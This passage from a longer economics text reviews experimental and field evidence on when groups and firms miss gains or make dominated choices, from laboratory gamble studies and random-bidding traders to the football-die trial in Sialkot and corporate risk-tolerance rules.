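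Groups of three were wrong 9.2 per cent of the time in the main task, less often than two simple explanations predict. If three people with a 29.4 per cent error rate took a majority vote, they would be wrong about 21 per cent of the time. The second explanation is that a fraction x of people know the right answer and always convince their partners, while groups without such a person choose badly with probability α. Individuals would then be wrong α(1 − x) of the time and pairs α(1 − x)² of the time. The observed rates for individuals and pairs give x = 0.17 and α = 0.36, which predicts an error rate of 20 per cent for groups of three. Some groups must therefore have worked out together what none of their members knew at the start.

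In their 2012 review, *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, Gary Charness and Matthias Sutter drew on findings like these and urged researchers to identify which kinds of decision are better made by groups and which by individuals. A 2016 experiment separated what groups gain by talking from what they gain or lose by voting.

### Talking and voting have different effects

For *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk* (2016), Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues recruited 156 students in Rotterdam and divided them into groups of three. Everyone first chose alone. Then 21 groups decided by majority and 18 by unanimous agreement, while members of the other 13 kept choosing alone as a control. Finally, everyone chose alone again. From the individual choices, the researchers could work out how each group would have voted without discussion and compare this with what it actually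 did.

One of their tasks disguised a dominated gamble:

| | €35 | €30 | €10 | €5 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 20% | 5% | – | 15% | 60% |
| Gamble B | 25% | – | 10% | 5% | 60% |

Gamble B is better than A because it raises the €30 prize to €35 and some of the €5 prizes to €10. But someone who compares only the lists of prizes sees €30 in A where B has €10, and may choose A. Most choices in the first stage were wrong.

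Majority voting makes choices worse when most people are wrong. In the groups that later had to agree unanimously, 31.5 per cent of members' first-stage choices were right, but a majority vote on those choices would have been right only 22.2 per cent of the time. After discussion, the groups were right 48.9 per cent of the time. Practice accounts for part of the rise, since the control participants also improved, from 42.6 to 48.7 per cent. Most of the rest came from groups where somebody explained why one gamble was better, and members of those groups kept choosing better when they were alone again. Groups where nobody gave such an argument did no better than the control.

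### Groups and the independence axiom

One member of a group can show the others that a dominated gamble is the wrong choice, but other violations of expected utility are harder to demonstrate. Someone might prefer $20 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $27, yet prefer a 20 per cent chance of $27 to a 25 per cent chance of $20. Each choice may seem reasonable, but the second pair of gambles is the first with all the chances of winning divided by four. That cannot change which expected utility is larger, so the two choices are inconsistent. Economists call this pattern the common-ratio effect.

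Bone, Hey and Suckling (1999), in *Are Groups More (or Less) Consistent Than Individuals?*, tested whether pairs are more consistent with expected utility than individuals are. Pairs were inconsistent in nearly the same pattern as individuals, and, with one exception, taking part in a pair did not make people's individual choices more consistent. Kuon, Mathauschek and Sadrieh (1999), in *Teams Take the Better Risks*, likewise found almost no evidence that teams comply with expected utility better than individuals do.

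Baillon and colleagues found that groups can violate expected utility more often than individuals. The typical common-ratio pattern (safe first, then risky) rose from 38.9 to 56.2 per cent in groups that decided by majority and from 45.0 to 58.9 per cent in groups that needed unanimity, but stayed at about 39 per cent in the control. A majority vote on the unanimity groups' earlier individual choices would have produced the pattern 63.3 per cent of the time, so discussion did not cause the increase. Most of the increase disappeared when people chose alone again.

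Teams therefore tend to correct errors that someone can point out, but they can keep or magnify inconsistencies that feel like matters of taste. A firm whose board never picks a plainly worse gamble may still make choices that don't fit any expected-utility function.

### How pooled choices mislead

Voting can make a group inconsistent even if most of its members are consistent. In an example from Baillon and colleagues, 30 per cent of people choose the safe option in both questions, 30 per cent choose the risky option in both, and 40 per cent choose safe first and risky second. So 60 per cent of people are consistent. But 70 per cent choose safe in the first question, and 70 per cent choose risky in the second. In a random group of three, the probability that at least two members belong to a 70 per cent majority is

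3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784.

No group can choose the risky option first and the safe option second, because that would take two members who always choose the risky option and two others who always choose the safe one. The chance that a group chooses the safe option first and the risky option second is therefore 0.784 + 0.784 − 1 = 0.568, so most groups are inconsistent even though most people are consistent. Other mixtures of people produce the opposite result, in which most people are inconsistent but most groups are consistent.

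Averages can even show a pattern that no member of the group shows. Suppose Ann values a dollar received in t years at 0.9ᵗ dollars today, and Bob values it at 0.5ᵗ. Each discounts at a constant rate. Their average value for the dollar is $1 if it arrives today, $0.70 if it arrives in one year and $0.53 if it arrives in two. The average falls by 30 per cent in the first year, by 24 per cent in the second and by only about 10 per cent a year after a decade. Someone who fitted a model to these averages would conclude that the typical person is much more impatient about the near future than about the distant future, which is true of neither Ann nor Bob.

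*Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone's Individual Preferences* warns that researchers still routinely test theories of individual choice on pooled data. Pooled choices can appear to fit one theory even when every person fits a rival one. A larger sample does not help, because the pattern is real in the population as a whole. Hey and Pace (2014) note in *Changes in Individual and/or Aggregate?* that most papers on experiments with individuals focus on average behaviour, even though participants may behave differently. A group's choices are poor evidence about its members, and tests on individuals do not predict whether a group of them will be consistent.

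Market prices have a similar property, which Evans discussed in a 1997 article on whether markets reduce violations of expected utility. Suppose five people bid for a gamble and the middle bid sets the price. The other four can bid inconsistently from one gamble to the next without affecting the price, as long as each stays on the same side of the middle bid, so the price reflects only the middle bidder's consistency.

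### Traders that bid at random

Traders in a double auction call out offers to buy and sell, and anyone can accept an offer at any time. In the laboratory, these markets usually realise nearly all the possible gains from trade. In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how much this depends on the traders' intelligence by replacing people with zero-intelligence traders, programs that made random offers. The only restriction was that a buyer could not offer more than the good was worth to it, and a seller could not accept less than its cost. The programs also realised nearly all the gains.

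A small example helps explain why. A seller has one item that costs $20 and asks for a random amount between $20 and $100. One buyer values the item at $100 and bids a random amount up to $100. Another values it at $40 and bids a random amount up to $40. The largest possible gain is $80, from a sale to the first buyer. If the seller keeps meeting one of the two at random until a bid covers the asking price, the first buyer gets the item 86 per cent of the time, because that buyer can bid higher. The average gain is 90 per cent of the $80. If both buyers bid at once and only the higher bid counts, the figure rises to 96 per cent. The budget limits and the auction rules produce these gains, even though none of the traders tries to make a profit.

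Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that random traders' prices settle near the competitive level, as Gode and Sunder's had, only when supply and demand have certain shapes. Suppose every buyer values an item at $100, every seller has a cost of $50, and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition among the sellers should push the price down to about $50. But random traders bid anything up to $100 and ask anything from $50 to $100, so the average price is somewhere between $67 and $83. The market still realises every gain, because each sale creates $50 whatever the price. The objection therefore does not affect Gode and Sunder's result about efficiency, but it undermines any claim that random traders can replace intelligent ones in every respect.

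Trading rules also affect how much human traders gain. *Competitive Market Institutions* reports experiments in which double auctions realised significantly more of the potential gains than sealed bids and offers, although the sealed procedure improved when buyers could state how much they would buy at each price. Sherstyuk, Phankitnirundorn and Roberts (2020) ran double auctions in which supply and demand changed at random each period and people could either buy or sell. These markets were more efficient when the potential gains were large, but they performed less reliably than markets in the stable conditions of most earlier experiments.

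Capable bargainers miss sales under one set of rules, while programs that act at random capture almost all the gains under another. This differs from Soares's expectation that competent agents would secure certain gains.

### Arbitrage against people who reverse themselves

Some people prefer a likely small prize to an unlikely large one but put a higher price on the unlikely one. This preference reversal makes them vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose Dora would pay or accept $5 for the unlikely prize and $3 for the likely one, but prefers the likely one. An experimenter can sell her the unlikely prize for $5, swap it for the likely one, and buy that back for $3, leaving her with no prize and $2 less than she started with.

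In 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu took money from laboratory participants by exploiting their preference reversals. Reversals became much less common after participants had lost money this way a few times. The experiment supports the idea that people learn to avoid sure losses in markets if someone exploits them repeatedly and they notice. People who miss a gain don't get this feedback. Bargainers who fail to trade, for example, go home with what they brought and may never learn that a deal was possible.

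### Small stakes and assigned values

Participants in most of these experiments earned little for a right answer. In Charness and colleagues' main task, choosing the worse gamble cost about 3 cents on average. People might think harder about a decision worth a million dollars, in which case the experiments overstate how many errors firms make. Higher stakes can also give people more reason to bluff. When Fiorina and Plott ran their committees with high and with low payments, the results differed considerably. They concluded that many psychological experiments with unmotivated participants might be of little use for understanding politics.

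Small details of procedure can also change what a committee decides. Fiorina and Plott let their committees decide when to stop. An earlier pair of researchers had ended each session as soon as one proposal had beaten five others. If Fiorina and Plott had used that rule and members had behaved the same way, 17 of 40 committees would have reached a different decision.

Knowing every value is the experimenter's greatest advantage, but it also makes laboratory groups different from real ones. Students in a laboratory read their values off a card, whereas a farmer does not know exactly what an extra day's work on a particular plot would produce, and a manager may have only a rough idea of what a machine is worth to another department. Such people can miss gains because they don't know their own values, a possibility that an experiment with assigned values rules out. Most laboratory groups also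 have only an hour, while people outside the laboratory have years to learn, colleagues to consult and contracts to write.

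## Field studies of gains left untaken in farms and firms

Outside the laboratory, economists cannot set what each outcome is worth to a group's members, so what looks like a missed gain can have several causes. Some members may block a change because they would lose from it, or the people in charge may not know about the gain or may not believe in it. The change may also have a cost that the economist overlooked, in which case there may be no gain.

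### A better way to cut pentagons

Factories in Sialkot, a city in Pakistan, make about 30 million footballs a year. Most of the balls consist of 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons, which workers called cutters stamp out of sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. Hexagons fit together with little waste, but pentagons leave gaps, and even experienced cutters wasted 20 to 24 per cent of each sheet. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, describe a new die they designed to pack the pentagons more tightly. It raised the yield of a sheet from about 250 pentagons to at least 272.

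For the median firm, the new die reduced the cost of material per pentagon by 6.76 per cent. Pentagons use about a third of the material, and material makes up about 45 per cent of the cost of a ball, so the total cost falls by

0.0676 × 0.33 × 0.45 = 1.0 per cent.

The die also slows cutters down. Their pay is about 0.45 per cent of the cost of a ball, and they spend about a third of their time on pentagons. Even if that work took twice as long and the firm paid for all the extra time, costs would rise by only 0.15 per cent. The median firm would therefore save about 0.8 per cent overall, or $413 a month. Profit margins were about 8 per cent, so this would raise its profit by about a tenth. Atkin and colleagues put the cost of switching at $208 per cutter, which the median firm would recover in 43 days.

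In May 2012, the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms, $300 in cash to 18 others and nothing to 79. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had used the die to make more than 1,000 balls. One firm that had been given nothing had bought 40 of the dies. It was among the largest in the city and paid its cutters a monthly salary with a performance bonus, whereas more than 90 per cent of firms paid cutters by the piece.

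Cutters paid by the piece had good reason to dislike the new die, because it slowed them down. If cutting pentagons took twice as long, each ball would take a third longer and a cutter would earn a quarter less per hour. In later timings, the new die was only 27 per cent slower, which would reduce hourly earnings by about 8 per cent. But cutters did not know this beforehand, and some misled owners about how well the die worked.

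Owners had reason to listen to their cutters, because the two often want the same thing. In 1994, firms in Sialkot began switching to a die that cut two pentagons at once. The die saved no material, but it let cutters work faster and so earn more. All 14 owners who could remember how long the switch took said it was less than six months, and 23 of 24 recalled no resistance from cutters.

### A month's pay for one cutter and one printer

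To test whether pay was the obstacle, Atkin and colleagues ran a second experiment in September 2013 with the 31 firms from the original group that were still in business. They reminded all 31 about the die. At 15 randomly chosen firms, they also explained the conflict over pay to the owner and offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's earnings for each. To collect the full amount, the workers had to show the owner that they could use the new method well.

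Thirteen firms in each group had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of the 13 that received the offer had adopted it, and none of the other 13 had, though one of them did later. The sample is small, but no other way of dividing the same firms between the two groups would have produced a larger difference.

Atkin and colleagues argue that the money was too small to have worked by covering a hidden cost of switching. If owners thought the die had an even chance of working as promised, the hidden costs would have to run to thousands of dollars to explain why most firms had ignored it for more than a year. Taking $320 off such costs (the payments to the two workers plus $50 for the owner's expenses) would have raised adoption by about 1 percentage point, whereas the offer raised it by 32. The predicted rise comes close, at 24 points, only if owners gave the die a 1 in 100 chance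 of working, which is hard to believe since each had seen a demonstration.

A reminder can't explain the result either, because the comparison firms received one too. It is harder to rule out that the offer persuaded owners by showing how strongly the researchers believed in their invention. Atkin and colleagues doubt this, because they had already visited every firm several times and spent far more than $320 surveying each one.

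An owner could have paid cutters for their extra time and still kept most of the saving, yet almost no owner had discussed such a payment with a worker. When the researchers asked 18 owners why, six said that workers would expect more payments in future. Other owners said that workers would find the payment unfair, and some said they had never thought of it. Cutters mostly said it was not their place to suggest changes to their pay.

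Conflict explains why cutters resisted the die, but not why owners didn't pay them to accept it. Atkin and colleagues think most owners knew they could tie pay to a new method but expected useful inventions to be too rare to make the change worthwhile. An owner who fears years of new wage demands also faces a cost that the estimate of $413 a month leaves out.

The researchers acted as the outsiders whom Wentworth and Lorell expected to arrange contracts for groups. At the median firm, a payment of $320 could produce savings of more than that every month. But five of the 15 owners refused the offer even though it cost them nothing. An outsider who wanted a share of the savings would probably have had even more trouble getting owners to agree.

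### Plots of land and used cars

Conflict within a family can also waste resources. In parts of Burkina Faso, husbands and wives farm separate plots. In *Gender, Agricultural Production, and the Theory of the Household* (1996), the economist Christopher Udry used survey records from the early 1980s to compare plots in the same household that grew the same crop in the same year. He reported that husbands' plots received more labour and nearly all the manure, and that wives' plots yielded much less. Extra manure does less good on a field that already has plenty, so the household could have grown more by moving some manure to the wife's plot. Udry estimated that households lost about 6 per cent of their output through such misallocation.

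This reduces the household's total harvest. For both husband and wife to have more, they would have to agree on how to divide the extra crop and trust each other to keep the agreement. A wife might hesitate to let her husband farm her plot, for example, if she could lose her claim to it.

The estimate also depends on the plots being comparable. Husbands may have kept the fields that respond best to manure, in which case putting more manure on those fields wastes less than it seems to. Udry compared plots of similar size, soil type and location, but no survey records everything a farmer knows about a field.

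Harounan Kazianga and Zaki Wahhaj questioned the explanation in *Gender, Social Norms, and Household Production in Burkina Faso* (2013). In their data, the head of the household got higher yields than everyone else, but men and women who were not heads got similar yields. They suggest that custom obliges the head to spend the income from some plots on things the whole family shares. This gives relatives a reason to work on those plots that they would lack if the head could keep the money. On this account, uneven farming is a side effect of an arrangement that persuades people to work for the family. The household still falls short of its largest possible harvest, but removing the arrangement could leave it with less.

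Conflict between separate businesses is easier to observe when they leave a record of their offers, as they do at the American wholesale auctions where dealers buy used cars. The seller sets a secret minimum price, and if the highest bid falls short, the seller and that bidder can haggle. Bradley Larsen analysed more than a quarter of a million of these sales in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (2021). He estimated that in over half of the failed negotiations, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did, and that the failures wasted between 12 and 23 per cent of the available gains.

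Larsen had to infer what each car was worth to the buyer and seller from bids and secret minimum prices, so the estimate is a range. But even dealers who bargain for a living clearly miss some sales, as Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem predicts.

### Missing records in Indian textile mills

The managers of a large firm may also miss a gain because they have never heard of it. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with large Indian textile firms. Consultants spent several months helping randomly chosen plants introduce standard management practices, such as recording defects every day, maintaining looms regularly and tracking stock. The comparison plants received only a short diagnosis of their problems and visits to collect data.

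The improvements were often simple. The firms held about four months' supply of yarn on average, some of which they did not know they had. Once the firms had catalogued it, designers could use the old yarn in new products. Without daily records, a faulty loom might keep spoiling cloth for weeks, because the workers who mended the cloth had no way to get the loom repaired. According to Innovation Growth Lab, an organisation that collects trials of business policy, the full programme cut defects by about a third and stocks by about a sixth, and raised output by 9.4 per cent.

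Productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year. Innovation Growth Lab estimates the extra profit at about $325,000 a year and the cost of the consulting at $75,000 per treated plant, after a 50 per cent discount. Even at the full price of $150,000, the extra profit would have covered the cost within six months.

The profit figure is less certain than the physical changes. The firms would not show the researchers their internal accounts, so Bloom and colleagues estimated what fewer defects, smaller stocks and higher output should be worth. The experiment also covered only 20 plants. Still, being observed is unlikely to have caused the improvement, because consultants visited the comparison plants as well. The firms also copied many of the practices to their other plants at their own expense, which suggests the owners thought the practices were worthwhile.

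Bloom and colleagues conclude that the firms had not adopted the practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. Some owners had not heard of the practices, and others did not believe they would help. PEDL (2017), a research programme on private enterprise in poor countries, notes in a review of management research that managers often don't know how well their own firm is run. Someone who wrongly thinks a firm is well managed has little reason to pay for advice.

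But ignorance and conflict are hard to separate. In the mills, better records made it harder for plant managers to steal yarn or cloth, and owners with these records delegated more decisions. Employees may therefore benefit when an owner lacks information. Atkin and colleagues suggest that conflicts like the one in Sialkot may explain some of the ignorance found in India.

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) returned to the mills nine years after the experiment. They reported in *Do Management Interventions Last?* that the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but still used many more than the comparison plants. Firms most often said that managers had left or that directors lacked time. If directors had better uses for their time, some of the practices may have cost more to maintain than the original estimates allowed. But a firm that dropped a practice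 because the only manager who understood it had left lost a gain it had already found.

Few practices spread from one firm to another, although many spread between plants of the same firm. But knowledge can spread poorly even within a firm. *What Drives Differences in Management?* (Bloom 2017) reports that about a third of the variation in management practices is between plants of the same firm. Such firms have at least one plant they could learn from, so a complete lack of information cannot fully explain the variation.

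### Rental cars sold too soon

A firm can have excellent records and still not know what would happen if it did something different. In *The Flat Rental Puzzle*, Cho and Rust (2010) studied a car-rental company that already made an average return of about 50 per cent a year on its cars. The company charged the same for old cars as for new ones and replaced its cars after less than three years.

Replacing cars early is expensive because they lose value fastest when they are new. The company paid $23,389 for one type of luxury car and sold it for $12,014 after an average of 2.7 years, a loss of $11.54 a day. Cho and Rust estimated that keeping the car for five years would reduce the loss to $6.84 a day. The car earned $34.81 a day in rent, so keeping it longer would be more profitable unless rental income fell by more than 13 per cent.

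They then built a model of the company's operations, with deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how much older cars would cost to maintain and how little customers would pay for them. In the model, the best policy was to keep cars about twice as long, which raised profit by 18 per cent for the luxury car, 37 per cent for a compact car and 139 per cent for a recreational vehicle. Under harsher assumptions, profit still rose by 6, 25 and 101 per cent.

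The company's managers worried that discounts on older cars would draw customers away from new ones. They had once tried a 20 per cent discount and abandoned it because too many people took it. They kept no records of the trial, so nobody knew whether it had raised or lowered total income. An earlier paper, Cho and Rust (2008), convinced the company to try again. Prat, the editor handling the 2010 paper, wanted to see the results before publishing it.

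From January to May 2007, four rural branches offered up to 40 per cent off rentals of cars more than two years old. Most customers already had other discounts, so the average rental price of an older car was only 13 per cent below that of a new one. The table compares the branches' rental income in these months with their income in the same months of the previous year.

| | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
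| Cars under two years old | $239,304 | $202,060 |
| Cars over two years old | $22,248 | $91,933 |
| Total | $261,552 | $293,993 |

Many customers switched to older cars, but total income rose by 12.4 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent at six similar branches without the discount.

This evidence is encouraging but weaker than that from the experiment in Sialkot. An executive picked the branches, all small, and ran the trial in the quiet season. The number of older cars rented at these branches rose from 15 to 108, while the number of newer ones fell only from 226 to 214, so some of the extra income may have come from having more cars available. The older cars also averaged only about two and a half years old. The trial could not test how customers would react to a five-year-old car, or whether breakdowns would damage the company's reputation.

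Cho and Rust acknowledge that their model could be wrong and that they knew little about the company's customers. The saving from slower replacement is fairly certain, since it depends mostly on resale prices, but the amount the company would lose in rent and goodwill is much less certain. A risk-averse executive might reject the plan for that reason.

Their own explanation draws on the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, or settling for a good enough option. Finding a profitable way to run thousands of cars is much easier than finding the best one, and experiments cost money. New companies may therefore copy successful ones, including their mistakes.

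### Uniform prices and unclaimed refunds

Chain stores appear to miss a similar gain. Shoppers in some neighbourhoods care less about price than those in others, so a chain could earn more by charging them more. Suppose a product costs a chain $1 per unit. The most profitable price is $2 in shops where a 1 per cent price rise reduces sales by 2 per cent, and $1.50 in shops where it reduces sales by 3 per cent. A chain with both types of shop loses profit by charging the same price in each.

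In *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (2019), Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow found that most American food, drug and general merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores. They estimated that the median chain gives up about $16 million in profit a year by doing so. People in the industry often told them that managers were slow to change, or that different prices could harm the chain's image.

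Uniform prices may be sensible if shoppers would resent paying more than people across town. DellaVigna and Gentzkow could measure how sales respond to price changes, but not how much business a chain would lose over the years if shoppers came to see it as unfair. The $16 million is therefore better read as how large such hidden costs would have to be to justify uniform pricing. Even if the gain is real, it is the chain's gain and not the combined gain of the chain and its customers, some of whom would pay more.

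A tax refund is much closer to a certain gain. For many years, an American company that made a loss could use it to reclaim tax it had paid on earlier profits. In *The Costs of Corporate Tax Complexity* (2021), Eric Zwick examined 1.2 million cases in which a company was eligible for such a refund and found that the company claimed it in only 37 per cent of them.

A company that does not claim the refund can still use the loss to reduce its tax in later years, which may be worth more if tax rates rise. But it has to wait for that saving, and it gets nothing if it never makes another profit. Zwick found that a simple comparison of costs and benefits could not explain why so few companies claimed.

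Small companies claimed the refund more often when they had a more sophisticated tax preparer. To separate the effect of preparers from differences between their clients, Zwick looked at companies that changed preparer, including some whose preparer had died or moved away. The finding points to ignorance, although a preparer who knows about the refund may have little reason to do extra paperwork when the money goes to the client.

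### Whether competition removes firms that miss gains

Economists have long argued that competition limits such mistakes, because firms that waste money lose business to firms that don't. Consistent with this, Bloom and Sadun find that firms are better managed on average where competition is stronger. They also find that older firms are better managed than young ones and differ less from each other, as one would expect if many of the worst closed early. But competition still leaves wide gaps, since management accounts for about 30 per cent of the differences in productivity between firms in the same country.

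Adoption can also take a long time. Atkin and colleagues cite a 1961 study by the economist Edwin Mansfield of new methods in the American iron and steel industry. All the major firms eventually adopted two of these methods, continuous annealing and a type of coke oven, but more than ten years passed before half of them had done so.

The figures from Sialkot suggest why. Its firms export almost all their footballs to markets that seem quite competitive. If all of a firm's rivals adopted the new die and cut their prices by the full 0.8 per cent, and the firm matched those prices without adopting the die, its profit margin would fall from about 8.4 to about 7.6 per cent. The owner would be poorer but could stay in business for years. Competition might close a firm that missed ten gains of this size while its rivals took them all, but it would put little pressure on a firm that missed one.

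Competition also works only if better firms can grow. In India, Bloom and colleagues found that limits on managers' time seemed to prevent well-run firms from taking business from badly run ones. But the treated firms opened more plants within three years, so better management may make growth easier. PEDL recommends that governments remove barriers to new firms and stop protecting inefficient ones.

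Competition puts even less pressure on firms to take a gain when all of them miss it, since none falls behind. Cho and Rust note that the company they studied already kept its cars about twice as long as most American rental companies did. The four largest American companies specialised in new cars and held nearly two-thirds of the market. A smaller rival, Rent-A-Wreck, rented out older cars at a discount, but it was only the ninth-largest company and had almost no presence at airports, where the industry earned about a third of its revenue.

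## Manager surveys and corporate utility functions

Most of a firm's decisions, including whether to adopt a new tool or keep its cars longer, are gambles. A firm with a single utility function would judge all these gambles by the same standard. Decision analysts, who use expected utility theory to advise organisations, often try to write down such a function. But managers in the same firm can differ widely in how much risk they will accept.

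### Putting a number on a firm's caution

To estimate a firm's risk tolerance, ρ, an analyst can ask an executive for the largest sum r at which the firm should accept an equal chance of winning r or losing half of r. If the firm has an exponential utility function, this one number determines all its choices between gambles. For a gamble that is small compared with ρ, the certain amount that would be just as good is about

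average payoff − variance/(2ρ),

where the variance measures how widely the payoffs spread around their average.

Analysts disagree about whom to ask, as Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, explains. Some interview the manager responsible for the decision. Others work with senior executives on one function for the whole firm, which it might even put in its charter, so that anyone who joins the firm or buys its shares accepts it. Their experience has produced several rules of thumb for a firm's risk tolerance:

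- one-sixth of the book value of its equity,
- 20 per cent of its market value,
- for an oil exploration unit, a quarter of its annual budget.

Firms may not act as their executives say they would. In 1996, Walls and Dyer inferred the risk tolerances of oil and gas firms from their investments and found that they were much lower than these interviews suggest. Executives' answers can also change during the interviews. One management team became less cautious after a long discussion of how much capital it had and whether it could afford to play the odds.

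### What diversified shareholders would want

Smith argues that a firm's risk tolerance should come from its shareholders, because managers have a legal duty to act in their interests. Suppose a shareholder with a risk tolerance of $100,000 has $10,000 invested in a company worth $10 billion. This person owns a millionth of the company and bears that share of each gain or loss, so they would want the company's risk tolerance to be a million times their own, or $100 billion.

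The choice of risk tolerance matters most for very large gambles. If the company had an equal chance of gaining $2 billion or losing $1 billion, its average gain would be $500 million. The table gives the certain amount that would be just as good:

| Basis for the risk tolerance | Risk tolerance | Equivalent certain amount |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent of market value | $2 billion | −$17 million |
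| All of market value | $10 billion | +$388 million |
| The shareholder's preference | $100 billion | +$489 million |

By the rule of thumb, the company should refuse the gamble. For the shareholder, it is an equal chance of gaining $2,000 or losing $1,000, which someone with this risk tolerance would gladly take.

More generally, if a shareholder's risk tolerance is a fraction p of their wealth, and they have invested a fraction f of that wealth in the company, they want its risk tolerance to be p/f times its market value. Smith concludes that if shareholders have no more than 5 per cent of their wealth in a company, its risk tolerance should be at least as large as its market value. Such a company would be nearly risk-neutral towards all but its largest gambles.

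The formula may also explain the lower figures. Someone whose risk tolerance is one-sixth of their wealth, and who has all of that wealth invested in the company, would want the company's risk tolerance to be one-sixth of its value. A manager whose savings and career both depend on the company is in roughly this position. But Smith believes that most managers try to serve shareholders and are too cautious because they dread losses and judge each gamble on its own.

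The case for near risk neutrality assumes that the gamble is unrelated to shareholders' other risks. The case is weaker for an investment that would fail in a recession, when their other shares would also fall. Smith also assumes that the payoffs include the costs of financial distress, such as expensive borrowing and a damaged reputation. Leaving these out would make the gamble look better than it is. However, Smith cites an analysis by Eric Bickel which suggests that such costs are too small to explain the gap between the rules of thumb and what shareholders would want.

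Excessive caution can also distort later decisions. Rabin and Bazerman (2019), in *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake*, describe an insurance firm that pays out billions of dollars a year but itself buys insurance against large individual claims. Suppose a second insurer covers whatever part of a claim exceeds $5 million. A claimant offers to settle for $5 million, when a trial would cost $6 million on average. Settling would save the two insurers an average of $1 million in total, but the first insurer would pay the whole settlement. It would lose at most $5 million at trial, and possibly less, so it has reason to refuse unless the second insurer contributes.

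### A gamble that most managers refused

In 1966, Ralph Swalm published a study of managers' utility functions in the *Harvard Business Review*. Smith cites it as evidence that attitudes to risk often vary considerably within the same firm, so that one manager may reject an investment that another would accept. Fishburn and Kochenberger later analysed Swalm's utility functions together with those from several other studies. According to Wehrung's *Risk taking over gains and losses*, they found that managers were mostly willing to take risks to avoid a loss.

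A group of publishing executives were much more cautious when a gamble could bring a gain. The economist Richard Thaler asked the heads of a company's divisions whether they would accept an investment with an equal chance of making $2 million or losing $1 million. Three of the 22 said yes, he recalls in an Outlook Business interview, *Overconfidence Is Extremely Costly*. The chief executive, also in the room, wanted all of them to accept.

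Accounts differ on how many executives there were. Enterprise Garage's *The “narrow framing” and “dumb principal” problem in corporate innovation*, a blog post that retells the story from Thaler's book *Misbehaving*, gives 23. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman's version, as summarised by Margin Notes, has 25. The number makes little difference to the argument, provided that the projects succeed or fail independently:

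| Projects | Expected total gain | Chance of an overall loss |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | $11 million | 6.7% |
| 23 | $11.5 million | 4.7% |
| 25 | $12.5 million | 5.4% |

With 25 projects, the company loses money only if eight or fewer succeed. The risk of a loss is slightly lower with 23 because eight successes are then enough for a profit.

If the projects all depended on the same thing, such as demand for advertising, taking more of them would not make a loss less likely. In the extreme case, 25 projects would amount to a single gamble with an equal chance of making $50 million or losing $25 million.

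A decision maker with an exponential utility function would refuse one project only if their risk tolerance was below about $2.1 million. Under the 20 per cent rule, a company with that risk tolerance would be worth about $10 million, which is implausibly small for one with more than 20 divisions that can each risk $1 million. We can therefore infer little from the refusals about what the company as a whole could afford.

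The managers had a personal reason to refuse. According to Enterprise Garage, they said they might get a pat on the back or a bonus of up to three months' salary if they succeeded, but could lose their jobs if they failed. Thaler blames the chief executive for these incentives. If only three of the 23 managers went ahead, the company would forgo an expected $10 million. Like the leather cutters in Sialkot, the managers were protecting themselves against a change that would mainly benefit someone else.

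But people also refuse good gambles when their jobs are safe. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, argue that decision makers treat each problem as unique and overlook how independent risks average out. In an experiment that Rabin and Bazerman describe, Shlomo Benartzi and Thaler offered students a package of 150 small gambles with a 1 in 300 chance of an overall loss. Only 49 per cent accepted, and on average participants thought the chance of a loss was 1 in 4. When the researchers showed students a picture of the possible totals, 90 per cent accepted.

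Managers may not weigh probabilities as expected-utility theory requires. *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* reviews studies of executives and concludes that they are quite insensitive to estimates of how likely possible outcomes are. A utility function fitted to a manager's answers about precise odds may therefore poorly predict that manager's decisions at work.

### Two departments that choose a worse total

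When departments differ in their attitudes to risk, the firm can end up with a gamble that is worse in every respect than another it could have had. Suppose a cautious legal department takes a sure gain of $240 over a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000. Meanwhile, the sales department has to choose between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000, and it takes the gamble. The table adds up the results for the firm:

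| | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| The departments' choices | +$240 | −$760 |
| The opposite choices | +$250 | −$750 |

The opposite choices would leave the firm $10 better off at every probability level, so they first-order stochastically dominate the departments' choices. Yet each department may have a consistent utility function.

Ann and Bob had the same problem when they quoted different prices for a ticket on a new law. The legal department in effect sells a 25 per cent chance of $1,000 for $240. The sales department in effect buys such a chance for $250, because it chooses a loss of $1,000 with a 25 per cent chance of getting the money back over a certain loss of $750. An outsider could buy the chance from one department, sell it to the other and keep $10.

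The departments could also trade with each other. If the legal department sold its chance to the sales department for $245, and the sales department took its sure loss of $750, each would be $5 better off. The firm would save $10 without anyone becoming more or less cautious, but someone would have to notice that the two decisions were connected.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman devised this pair of choices for individuals. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated the experiment in London with real money, using pounds and amounts a hundredth as large. Although both choices were on the same page, 28 per cent of participants chose the dominated combination. So did 66 per cent of respondents in a survey of the American public that used the original amounts in dollars but paid no money. When the researchers instead listed the combined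 results, these figures fell to zero and 6 per cent. Most people who chose the worse total therefore did so because they failed to add up the choices, and in a firm there may be nobody who sees both.

Even an executive who isn't a reckless gambler can leave a firm with a worse gamble than it could have had. Rabin and Bazerman imagine an executive with two meetings. In the first, the executive turns down a sure $70 million for an equal chance of $64 million or $78 million. In the second, the executive refuses an equal chance of gaining $10 million or losing $6 million. The executive has risked $6 million to gain an extra $8 million, but refused to risk the same amount to gain $10 million. The opposite choices would have given the firm an equal chance of $64 million or $80 million, which is better than an equal chance of $64 million or $78 million.

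### Who can end up with a dominated total

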